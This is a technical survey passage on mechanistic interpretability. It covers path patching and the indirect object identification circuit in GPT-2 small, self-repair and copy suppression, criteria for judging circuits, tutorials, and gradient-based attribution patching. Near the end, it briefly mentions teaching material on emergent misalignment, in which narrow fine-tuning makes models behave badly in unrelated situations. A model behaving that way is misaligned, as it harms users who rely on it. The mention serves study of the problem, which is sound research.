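3. Run it on the IOI sentence again, but set the sender's output to its value from the first pass and freeze every other head's output at its value from the second. The MLP layers and LayerNorms compute as usual. Save the query that 9.9 computes from this altered stream.
4. Run the IOI sentence a last time with no change except that 9.9 receives the saved query. Everything after it computes as usual. Compare the logit difference with the original one.

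Because the heads in layer 8 are frozen in the third pass, they can't respond to the change in 7.9, and the saved query reflects only the effects of that change that don't pass through them. In the fourth pass, the changed query has its full effect on the rest of the model. The term "direct" is slightly loose here, since the MLP layers between the sender and the receiver do respond, so a route from 7.9 through the MLP of layer 8 to 9.9 counts as direct.

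When the receiver is the final residual stream, the fourth pass only converts the saved stream to logits, and the result is the sender's direct effect on the answer. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, the method is a form of noising, because it copies activations from the altered prompt into the intact one. Patching an important connection therefore lowers the logit difference. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. The first two passes are the same for every sender, so testing all 108 heads in layers 0 to 8 against the query of head 9.9 takes 2 + 2 × 108 = 218 passes per pair.

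### From the answer back to the names

The table shows the whole circuit in the order information flows through it. Wang and colleagues found it in roughly the opposite order, starting from the logits and looking at each step for earlier heads that affected the ones they had already found.

| Class | Heads | Attend from | Attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" |
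| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Final "to" | Second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Final "to" | Varies |

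The researchers first patched the direct path from each head to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference considerably, while patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so those two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

A large effect shows that a head matters, but not what it does. The first three heads attended to the right name with an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. To check this, Wang and colleagues measured the heads over 500 samples and found that the weight a head gave a name had a correlation above 0.81 with how much its output favoured that name's logit. They then simulated a head attending only to one name, by passing the residual stream at that name through the head's value and output matrices and converting the result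 to logits. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, against less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 scored 98% on the same test when the sign of the output was reversed, against an average of 12%, so they suppress the names they attend to.

Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". The name movers' attention depends on their queries at the final "to" and their keys at the names. "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contains little about the task, and the researchers concentrated on the queries. Using path patching, they identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called these four "S-inhibition heads" because the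 heads normally inhibit attention to the subject.

The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. From there they could be carrying the name itself, or the position of its earlier occurrence, or both. The simple corrupted prompt in which Mary gives the drink can't settle this because it changes the name and the position together. Wang and colleagues therefore made prompts that change one at a time. Replacing all the names with random ones keeps the positions but removes the information about the name. Swapping the first two names, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", keeps the repeated name but moves its first occurrence to where "Mary" was. They then used ordinary activation patching to copy the outputs of all four heads from these prompts into the original ones, with these logit differences:

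| Information about the name | Position kept | Position inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The values fit a simple sum quite well:

$$LD \approx 2.31\, s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, s_{\text{name}}$$

Each $s$ is 1 when the patch keeps that information and −1 when the patch inverts it, and $s_{\text{name}}$ is 0 for random names. The position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the name. GPT-2 small largely solves this task by passing the name movers a pointer to the position they should not attend to. Lengthening the start of the sentences without changing the distance between the two "John"s left the result almost unchanged, at 3.57 instead of 3.56, which suggests that the pointer encodes a relative distance. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the model represents it.

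The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from heads that wrote it into the residual stream at the second "John". Path patching into their values identified four such heads. Two of them, 0.1 and 3.0, attend straight from the second "John" to the first. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the token after the first "John", as induction heads do. For this they need earlier heads to mark "went" as the token that follows "John". Path patching into their keys at "went" identified 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the previous token.

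Wang and colleagues tested these classes outside IOI, on sequences of 100 random tokens that each appeared twice. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to a token's earlier occurrence, 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that occurrence, and 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token. This is good evidence because the random sequences weren't chosen to suit the circuit. The evidence is weaker for the three remaining members, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9. They came from a separate search through the S-inhibition heads' keys, their attention patterns are blurrier, and 0.10 didn't show up as a duplicate token head on the random sequences.

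A final patch confirmed that the pointer comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Giving these heads the wrong position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads directly. Giving them a different repeated name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect, so the S-inhibition heads must get the name some other way, probably from the token "John" itself.

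The induction heads were a surprise because they are known for continuing repeated sequences, which here would mean predicting "went" after the second "John". In this circuit, their output mainly gives later heads the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not investigate how that works, and they also skipped several checks on these heads' weights for lack of time.

### Backup heads and negative heads

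To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from about 3.56 to 3.4. Repeating the path patching on the ablated model showed that other heads had taken over. They selected eight of these using a 2% effect cut-off, which they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, and the other four vary. For example, heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend to both names equally and copy both. Head 10.7, which normally lowers the right answer's logit, slightly raised it after the ablation.

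This is a serious problem for using ablation to measure importance, since ablation alone would have made the name movers look nearly irrelevant. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Daniel Filan asked Nanda how anyone could know that such a head mattered. Nanda answered that activation patching and direct logit attribution both show that it does. In the path patching experiments, the frozen heads can't change in response to the sender, so the backups don't affect the measurement.

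Researchers now call this compensation self-repair and have since found it in other models. Wang and colleagues suspected that it comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so may encourage redundancy. A later study of the negative heads suggests that part of it has a different cause.

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues examined head 10.7 on ordinary text instead of IOI sentences and found that it corrects naive copying. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". To test how much of the head's behavior this explains, they removed everything the head does except suppressing tokens that the model is already predicting. This suppression alone reproduced 76.9% of the head's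 effect on the model's predictions.

In IOI, copy suppression works against the right answer. The name movers raise the logit for "Mary", a word that has already appeared, so head 10.7 lowers it. Without the name movers, there is much less to suppress, so the negative heads stop lowering the answer and the logit difference recovers. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the self-repair in IOI to the two negative heads and the rest to other mechanisms, including the backup heads. They also found evidence of copy suppression in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation for self-repair. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the negative heads hedge the model's predictions to avoid large losses from confident mistakes. McDougall and colleagues' results fit that guess fairly well, since they found that copy suppression improves the model's calibration and lowers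 its overall loss.

### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's mean logit difference and $F(C)$ the mean logit difference when the output of every head outside the circuit $C$ is replaced with its reference average.

Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. For the 26-head circuit it was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, hence the often-quoted figure that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. This number is less impressive than it sounds, because a naive circuit of 13 heads came closer to the full model, within 0.1. The naive circuit left out the backup heads, the negative heads and the three blurrier ones. Omitting the negative heads may partly explain the closer match, because those heads lower the logit difference.

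Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) also pointed out, in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, that the faithfulness criterion compares two averages, so errors on individual sentences can cancel. A circuit whose logit difference was too high by 2 on half the sentences and too low by 2 on the other half would get a perfect score.

Completeness is meant to catch missing parts. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one of them. A circuit with just one would be perfectly faithful, but removing that one from both the circuit and the model would expose the gap, because the model would still work and the circuit wouldn't. Wang and colleagues therefore require

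$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

to be small for every set $K$ of components in the circuit. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so they could only test samples. When they removed random sets or entire classes of heads, the circuit and the model stayed close together, while the naive circuit did clearly worse. This is where the extra 13 heads earn their place. But when they built up $K$ one head at a time, choosing heads to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The naive circuit had similarly large gaps on this test. The worst sets mixed heads from several classes, for example 2.2, 4.11, 5.5 and 10.7, which made it hard to tell what the circuit lacks. The circuit therefore fails the hardest test of completeness.

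Minimality requires every head in the circuit to make a difference. Because many heads duplicate each other, removing one from an intact circuit may change little, so for each head Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal its contribution. For instance, with the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing head 8.10 lowered the circuit's logit difference by 0.77, from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, but the threshold was low. The weakest backup heads changed the logit difference by only about 0.04, or 1% of the original logit difference.

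### When both names appear twice

If GPT-2 small finds the answer by ruling out the name that appears twice, repeating the correct name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before the clause in which John gives something away, so that both names appear twice. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the share of cases in which the subject had the higher logit rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. The extra sentence alone wasn't responsible, since that share was only 0.4% when the sentence repeated "John" instead.

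The circuit led to a correct prediction about new inputs, which is stronger evidence than another patching result on the same templates, but the authors admit that someone could have found these examples without it. The result also counts somewhat against the three-step algorithm, because discarding every repeated name would leave no answer here, yet the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one in about 77% of cases.

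*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the original circuit does better on such passages than the full model. The circuit allows only the second mention of the subject to reach the duplicate token heads and ablates the routes from all other tokens. It therefore doesn't detect that "Mary" is also repeated, and the repetition can't interfere with its prediction. Path patching on the new passages gave a circuit with all the original components and 10 added connections, which carry the signal from the repeated "Mary". The heads that Wang and colleagues identified thus generalized well to these variants, but the connections between them were specific to the original templates.

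### What the study left unexplained

The largest gap is the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads because only heads move information between positions, and they left all 12 MLP layers intact in every test of the circuit. The 87% is therefore the performance of the 26 heads together with every MLP in the model. No single MLP layer after the first mattered much, but ablating all of those later layers together gave a logit difference of −1.1, which means the model preferred the wrong name. The MLPs are therefore necessary for IOI, but the circuit doesn't show what they do.

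The authors also didn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or what role LayerNorm plays. They looked only briefly at a larger model, GPT-2 medium. A small number of heads wrote most of the answer directly in that model too, but some of them didn't attend to either name, so the same explanation may not apply.

### Testing a whole set of paths

Wang and colleagues used path patching to search for connections, changing one at a time and looking for a large effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also at Redwood, adapted it to test a finished explanation. The researcher lists the paths from input to output that are supposed to matter, feeds a different input to all the other paths at once, and checks whether the output stays the same.

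This requires changing the input to one path without disturbing another that passes through the same component. Their solution is to rewrite the network so that every path has its own copy of the input. In a small network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$ that add to a residual stream, the output is

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each path, and labelling each copy gives

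$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test the claim that $f_1$ doesn't use the output of $f_0$, the researcher changes only $x_3$. Suppose $f_0$ doubles its input and $f_1$ squares it. With an input of 1, the network gives 12. Changing $x_3$ to 3 gives $f_1(6 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 52$, an error of 40. Changing every copy to 3 gives 90, a difference of 78. The proportion explained is 1 − 40/78, or about 49%, so the claim is poor. On a real model, the researcher averages the error and the difference over many pairs of inputs. The averages use the size of each error, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

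They applied this to induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. In the simplest explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses only that mark and the tokens themselves. This mechanism is real, but it explained just 28.2% of what the two induction heads contributed to the model's predictions. Allowing other first-layer heads to pass on information about the current token raised the figure to 48.6%, and allowing matches on several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. They then noticed that one of the two heads also copies words that tend to recur, whether or not the preceding word matches. Including this brought the total to 73.5%.

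A second experiment compared patching with cruder methods on GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which the model usually continues with another number. Adding noise to the inputs of head 5.6 lowered the probability of a number from 88.1% to 82.5%, whereas patching in the head's value for a different number left it at 88.0%. Head 5.6 probably helps the model detect that a number is present but carries little information about which number it is. Noise disturbs both kinds of information, so it flags more heads, while patching from a matched prompt can separate the two.

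The method can give a perfect score to an incomplete set of paths, a problem the completeness test was designed to catch. If several identical components decide an output by majority vote, any majority of them reproduces it, so the proportion explained is 100% even though the rest also contribute. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore say that a good score shows that a set of paths is sufficient, not that it is complete. They had tried the method only on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

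The name "path patching" soon spread further than the exact procedure. *The Same But Different* (2024) calls path patching the most standard and widely accepted technique in mechanistic interpretability, and uses it mainly because wide adoption makes results easier to trust and compare with earlier work. It briefly describes the method as replacing a head's value on one input with its value on another, which would also describe ordinary activation patching. This assessment of path patching is one paper's opinion, but the reasoning shows how a method can stay the default once enough people use it.

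### Redwood's copy of EasyTransformer

Wang and colleagues published the code for all their experiments in Redwood's fork of EasyTransformer. They wrote that the library made this kind of research easy and that they had added some functions to it. They also thanked Nanda for feedback and compared their use of averages for ablation with a similar correction in his work with Lieberum on grokking. The library's design suits path patching, which saves activations in two runs, replaces them in two more, and needs each head's queries, keys and values under separate names.

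The study may not have depended on the library, since Redwood also had its own software. After finishing the IOI study, Conmy wrote in *Automatic patching for discovering circuits* that he and his colleagues were developing a follow-up with Redwood's in-house tools, and he described his public version as an unmaintained prototype. The reasons Wang and colleagues gave for choosing IOI concerned the task, not the software.

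The Redwood study's influence on TransformerLens is easier to see. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a video with three of the study's authors, Nanda called their circuit "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model. He directed viewers to his library, Redwood's code, and a notebook of his own showing how to begin exploring such a task. TransformerLens uses IOI as the worked example in one of its demos and credits the Redwood study for it.

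## Tutorials, problem lists and the circuit studies that followed, 2022 to 2023

Wang and colleagues published the code for their IOI study in the *Easy Transformer* repository as a one-time release, which they did not plan to maintain. In the README, they recommend TransformerLens to anyone interested in the field and point to a TransformerLens demo that covers several of their experiments. Many newcomers probably first encountered activation patching through that demo or similar exercises.

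### The exploratory demo

Nanda wrote TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* to show "what exploratory analysis looks like in practice". The notebook is undated, but it was available by about the end of 2022, when he was telling people to copy it. He doesn't claim that the analysis is rigorous. He aims to "speed run" the search for suggestive evidence of the IOI circuit, using general techniques and code that readers can paste into their own projects.

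He first checks that GPT-2 small can do the task. On one sentence about John and Mary, the model gives "Mary" a probability of 70% and "John" 4.5%. He then builds eight prompts from four sentence frames, using each frame twice with the roles of the names swapped. The mean logit difference is 3.55, almost the same as Wang and colleagues' 3.56. The close match is partly luck, since the eight values range from 1.72 to 5.77.

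Before running any experiments, Nanda asks the reader to guess how a transformer could solve the task. He suggests that the model might collect all the names at the last token and then delete the repeated one, which an MLP layer would probably do. Alternatively, an attention head might avoid attending to the repeated name. Direct logit attribution can help decide between these possibilities because it shows whether MLPs or heads write the answer.

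Nanda uses a technique known as the logit lens to convert the residual stream after each layer into a logit difference between the right and wrong names. The difference stays near zero until layer 7, gets nearly all of its increase from the attention heads in layer 9, and then falls somewhat. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 contribute most of the increase. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 reduce the difference. Head 10.7 alone contributes about −1.9, which makes the wrong name about seven times more likely relative to the right one. Nanda then plots the attention patterns of the strongest heads of each kind, and both kinds attend to the right name.

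He starts patching only after that. He patches the residual stream at every layer and position, then the output of each attention layer and each MLP layer, and finally each head. He patches the heads three times, replacing first the whole output, then only the value vectors, and then only the attention weights. This takes 180 + 360 + 432 = 972 patched passes, each covering all eight prompts. At a twentieth of a second per pass, they take less than a minute.

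The last two sweeps are the most informative. Patching the values matters for heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, so the important difference there is in the information they move. For heads 3.0, 5.5, 6.9, 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10, patching the attention weights matters instead, which points to a difference in which tokens they attend to. Nanda guesses from this that the early heads detect the repeated name, the middle ones move that information to the last token, and the late ones use it to determine which name to copy.

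All ten of these heads belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues published. This is a good result for so little work, although Nanda acknowledges that he already knew the answer. He misses most of the backup heads, which have little effect until someone ablates the name movers. He also misses 2.2 and 4.11, the heads that mark the token after the first mention of the repeated name. The two prompts are identical up to the second mention, so patching these heads at that earlier token can't change anything, and more patching with the same pair wouldn't have revealed their role.

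Other people did reuse the code. In EleutherAI's *TRLX exploratory analysis*, for example, the author fine-tuned GPT-2 to write only negative film reviews and adapted parts of the demo to compare the original and fine-tuned models.

### ARENA's replication and the 50-line tutorial

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a training programme for people who want to work on AI safety. Callum McDougall wrote its interpretability exercises, which use TransformerLens. TransformerLens' maintainers recommend the exercises in their README as "a comprehensive practical introduction" that is "full of snippets to copy", with solutions. The programme's second edition, in 2023, devoted eight days to transformers and interpretability together, according to its README. ARENA lists finding the IOI circuit and finding induction heads in a two-layer model among the highlights of that chapter.

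Learners in the IOI set go further than readers of the demo. According to *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, an unsigned study guide to the material, they set up the task and its metric, use direct logit attribution, move on to activation patching and path patching, and end with a full replication of the paper. They learn both the quick methods and the more careful ones on a single example whose answer is already known, so they can check their work. Using one example also gives everyone who takes the course the same picture of what a circuit looks like.

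Stefan Heimersheim wrote the 50-line tutorial during the winter 2022 round of SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers. Posting as StefanHex, he promised that readers could "get up to speed doing practical Mechanistic Interpretability research" in a weekend. He published the post by 27 January 2023, the date of a correction in it.

Heimersheim uses a different task from IOI. The prompt is "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", which GPT-2 continues with "Hart". The model needs the surname and both mentions of the first name to do this. He makes three corrupted prompts, each changing one of these three words, and patches the residual stream from each into the clean run. Nanda's demo does the reverse, patching from clean into corrupted. With "Hart" changed to "Carroll", a single patch at the surname after layer 6 makes the model answer "Carroll", and "Hart" falls to rank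 1,920.

Repeating the patch at each layer and position shows where the information goes. The surname stays at its own position until about layer 10, then moves to the last token. The first name moves to the surname's position around layer 4, and from there it reaches the last token around layers 5 and 6. The model seems to store "the word before me was Alex" at "Hart", which is the information an induction head needs to find "Hart" later.

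In GPT-2 these movements are spread over several layers. Heimersheim suspected that a model much larger than the task requires adds variations of the same algorithm, or that dropout was responsible. He switched to a two-layer model, where the plots are much cleaner, and patched its heads one at a time. Head 1.6 has by far the largest effect, followed by 0.1, 0.2 and 1.1. Patching each head at each position suggests roles for them that mostly match the attention patterns. Head 0.2 attends to the previous token and 1.6 to the surname. He was fairly sure that these two heads form an induction circuit, but left the possible role of 0.1 and some further checks for later.

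Changing the model is reasonable in a tutorial, but a researcher who always did this would learn mainly about models and tasks in which a few heads produce the behavior.

### A list of problems and advice on choosing them

In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a series of posts aimed mainly at newcomers, Nanda counted perhaps three published examples of well-understood circuits in language models and wanted at least 20. GreaterWrong's *Transformer Circuits*, an index of forum posts, dates two posts in the series to 31 December 2022 and 6 January 2023. In a talk, *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda told his audience that the talk was partly an advertisement for the series.

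He graded the problems from A to D. A beginner might finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks, while D problems are ambitious and only roughly defined. The post on circuits in real language models has more than 30 problems. They include explaining how GPT-2 small completes a three-letter acronym from the words it stands for and how it turns a name into an email address, which nobody had done. About ten problems extend the IOI study, and one of these is to find out what the negative name movers do in other text.

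Nanda thought the most tractable problems resemble an algorithm and end in a single token, with one natural right answer and one natural wrong answer whose logits a researcher can compare. IOI was his prime example. He advised people to copy his exploratory demo, run their own prompts through it to find the components that matter, and then use more rigorous techniques such as path patching. He preferred the smallest model that could do the task, since large models are slow and need expensive hardware.

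*Card view for COP 7*, an online tracker for the problem list, records one person's hackathon work on sequences such as "1 2 3 4", in which head 9.1 appeared to output the next member for several kinds of sequence. Another person signed up for the same problem in April 2024. *Understanding neurons*, another part of the tracker, lists toy problems close to the original study, such as training a three-layer attention-only model on IOI to see whether it learns the circuit found in GPT-2 small. In July 2024, Nanda added a note that the list was fairly out of date, partly because it left out sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into more interpretable parts.

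His later advice on patching is more cautious. *How to Think About Activation Patching* (Nanda, 2023), published on 4 June, discusses what the technique "can and cannot teach us". He describes a model as a huge number of circuits, many of which are active on any given prompt. On an IOI sentence, some detect that the text is English, some detect that a name should come next, and some copy every name in the context. Most of these stay the same across a matched pair of prompts, so researchers can use patching to isolate the circuit that determines which of two names the model favours, without understanding the rest.

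One of Nanda's warnings applies to the demo. When the two prompts mirror each other, the logit difference runs from −x to x, so a patch that only destroys the model's preference brings it to 0 and scores 0.5. A head with an effect of 0.3 may have supplied the right name or just disrupted the wrong one. Nanda suggests thinking of the corrupted prompt as one with a third name, such as Charlie, where the model doesn't need the IOI circuit.

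He also distinguished incomplete work, which misses part of how a component does a task, from work that is too specific, which explains a component only on a narrow set of prompts. Patching requires choosing prompts, ideally similar ones, so it tends to produce specific explanations. A head that moves names in IOI sentences could do something unrelated in other text, and the patching results would look the same. He thought nearly all work on circuits in transformers had this tendency and was unsure whether this was bad. Specific results could still help someone debug a model, for instance, but predicting how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs may require a general understanding.

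### The shared template

The demo, the ARENA set and the 50-line tutorial differ in order and depth, but they use much the same steps. Each step suits a library built around cached activations and hooks:

| Step | Why it is easy with cached hooks |
|---|---|
| A short prompt with a one-token answer | The result of a patch is in the logits at the last position, so each patch costs one forward pass |
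| A matched prompt with the same number of tokens | The cached activation has the same shape as the one it replaces, and each position plays the same role in both prompts |
| The logit difference | With the LayerNorm scale fixed, it is a linear function of the final residual stream, so one measure serves both attribution and patching |
| A heat map over layers and positions | The residual stream has a hook point in every layer and a dimension for position |
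| A heat map over heads | `hook_z` keeps the heads separate, and GPT-2 small has only 144 of them |
| Attention patterns | The clean run has already stored them, so looking at them costs nothing |

The order also makes sense because the first heat map shows when information moves and between which positions, the second shows which heads could have moved it, and the attention patterns provide a quick check. *Finding circuits in language models*, from the same unsigned guide, requires learners to produce exactly one layer-by-position heat map and one result for a head.

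The template works poorly for tasks with long outputs. A researcher can score a fixed answer of several tokens in one pass, but this misses cases where the patch would make the model generate something else. If the model generates freely, the text in the two runs soon differs, so there is no single position at which to compare two logits.

Many tasks also have no obvious matched prompt. Swapping one name for another is easy, but it is much harder to edit an article so that only one aspect of its summary should change while every token stays aligned. Where matched prompts do exist, they usually belong to a narrow family. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) note that researchers typically discover and analyse circuits with a single narrowly defined prompt format.

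The template reveals less about MLP layers than about heads. Patching a whole MLP layer can show that it matters, but the layer has no equivalent of an attention pattern to suggest what it does, and a single layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons to search. This caused little trouble in the demo because the only MLP layer with a large effect was the first, which matters on almost any task. IOI mostly requires moving a name from one place to another, which heads do. On a task that requires calculation or recall of facts, the same heat maps could leave out the most interesting part of the computation.

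Activation patching is hardest to use on diffuse circuits, where computation is spread thinly over many components. Nanda wrote that patching is much less informative in these cases. The heat map would show many faint cells and no obvious place to start. Tasks that depend on diffuse circuits are also less likely to become finished circuit studies, so the published examples may make computation in models look more localised than it is.

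### Four studies that used or outgrew it

*Circuit Discovery*, a set of course notes from Bau Lab, dates the turn to complete circuits to 2022 and says that before then researchers had mostly used probing and patching to study parts of a computation. The notes list several later circuit studies, including work by Hanna and colleagues and by Heimersheim.

Heimersheim and Jett Janiak published *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* in February 2023. A docstring is a note inside a function that describes what the function does and often lists its arguments in order. If a function takes the arguments `load`, `size`, `file` and `last`, and its docstring has described the first two, the model should name `file` next. To do this, it has to find the last argument described, locate it in the function's definition, and copy the next argument.

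This study follows the template closely. The answer is a single token, and the metric compares its logit with the highest logit among the wrong argument names. The model has no MLP layers and only 32 heads, so a map over heads covers nearly the whole model. The main refinement is to use several corrupted prompts, which change the names in the definition or the docstring separately and so isolate different parts of the circuit. Heimersheim and Janiak also made nearly all of their plots for both patching directions. The circuit combines heads across three levels, and one head does different jobs at different positions in the prompt. A map that patches each head at all positions together would have combined the effects of those jobs into one number.

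Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien, who had also worked on the IOI study, chose a task for which no single answer is right. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), they gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next token should be a two-digit number above 32, so there are 67 valid answers, and a logit difference between two tokens would measure very little. They used a difference between sums of probabilities instead:

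$$PD = \sum_{y > 32} P(y) - \sum_{y \le 32} P(y)$$

A value of 1 would mean that the model puts all its probability on valid years. GPT-2 small averaged about 0.82. The matched prompt is the same except that the starting year ends in 01. Almost any two-digit ending is valid after 1701, so patching in activations from this prompt removes the signal that makes the model avoid years such as 1715.

"How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?" uses path patching to find a circuit that retains nearly 90% of the model's performance. The circuit's attention heads attend to the starting year and carry it to the last position, a pattern familiar from the IOI exercises. MLP layers near the end of the model then make the comparison by raising the probability of later years. Explaining this required studying what individual neurons in those layers add to the logits of different years. The prompt pair and the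 patching carried over from IOI, but the metric and this neuron analysis were different. The circuit also became active on several related tasks, which partly addresses Nanda's worry about results that are too specific.

In their copy suppression study, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues began with one component, head 10.7, and asked what it does outside IOI, a question close to one on Nanda's list. Ordinary text has no matched prompt or chosen pair of answers, so they measured changes in the model's whole distribution over next tokens instead of a logit difference.

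The researchers found that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect, averaged over general text. This figure measures something different from the 87% reported for the IOI circuit, and it is arguably better evidence that they understood the component. But they explained only one head in depth, and they had a good candidate because an earlier, narrower study had found it. This fits Nanda's view that specific work can be a first step towards general work.

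The fourth study shows how much of the template still applies to a much larger model that the open library could not load. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (July 2023), Tom Lieberum, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied Chinchilla, the company's own model, which has 70 billion parameters and 5,120 attention heads. They used multiple-choice questions, which limit the output to a single token (A, B, C or D). They examined how Chinchilla selects the letter for the right answer once it has determined that answer, but did not try to explain how it determines the answer.

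Direct logit attribution, attention patterns and activation patching all worked at this scale, and identified a small set of heads and MLP layers that produce most of the answer. Some of these, the "correct letter" heads, attend to the letter of the right option and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues then tried to work out how these heads recognise the letter. They compressed the heads' queries, keys and values into much smaller spaces without losing performance on ordinary questions, and found that the heads partly rely on a feature for an item's place in a list, such as "third item".

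With random labels in place of the usual letters, this explanation covered only part of the heads' behaviour. The techniques for locating components therefore scaled better than the understanding of what those components represent. The study also shows that the template could spread without TransformerLens, although Nanda was one of the study's authors.

### The teaching material in 2026

ARENA has grown well beyond its early exercises. *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, a post on Classmethod's engineering blog, reports five chapters as of August 2026, all public. The chapter on interpreting transformers is the largest, with 12 sets of exercises and a series of monthly problems. The material still includes the IOI set, which TransformerLens' README still lists as a notable tutorial.

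*New ARENA material* describes newer exercise sets on attribution graphs, which map how features inside a model influence each other on a given prompt, and on circuit-tracer, a library for building these graphs and running experiments on them. Another set covers emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Learners work with small models that show this behaviour and write automated graders for the models' responses, instead of comparing the logits of two names.

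The older recipe still appears in new tutorials. In *Activation Patching the Residual Stream*, published in July 2025, Rogers taught residual-stream patching on Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, using a different library, nnsight. The model's task is to pick from a list the person who shares an attribute with a given person. Heimersheim and Nanda begin their guide to patching by referring readers who need the basics to an ARENA tutorial and a post by Nanda.

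## Approximating and automating the patching search, 2023 to 2025

The tutorial sweeps finish in seconds, but the number of patched forward passes rises quickly with larger models and finer components. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla for a single 1,024-token prompt. Researchers also have to repeat the sweep over many pairs of prompts.

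Testing connections takes even longer, because their number grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has about 33,000 connections, including those involving MLP layers. At a twentieth of a second per pass, testing each connection once takes about 27 minutes for one pair of prompts. From 2023 onwards, some researchers used gradients to estimate the results of a whole sweep at once, while others wrote programs to carry out the search.

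### A whole sweep from three passes

In *Attribution Patching* (2023), Nanda described a fast way to estimate the effect of a patch by treating it as a small change and assuming that the model responds linearly. He had started this work at Anthropic and gave much of the credit to his team there.

Let $f(a)$ be the metric, such as the logit difference, when the model runs on the corrupted prompt with one activation set to the value $a$. Then $f(a_{\text{corr}})$ is the ordinary corrupted result and $f(a_{\text{clean}})$ is the patched one. A first-order Taylor expansion around the corrupted value gives

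$$f(a_{\text{clean}}) - f(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{corr}}}$$

The left side is the effect that activation patching measures. The right side needs only the two saved activations and a gradient, which measures how fast the metric changes as each number in the activation changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train neural networks, computes this gradient for every activation in one backward pass.

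The researcher runs the model forward on the clean and corrupted prompts, then backward from the metric on the corrupted prompt. Forward hooks save the activations and backward hooks save the gradients. To estimate the effect of each patch, the researcher subtracts the corrupted activation from the clean one, multiplies the difference by the gradient elementwise, and sums the products. Dividing by the difference between the clean and corrupted metric values gives the usual normalised effect.

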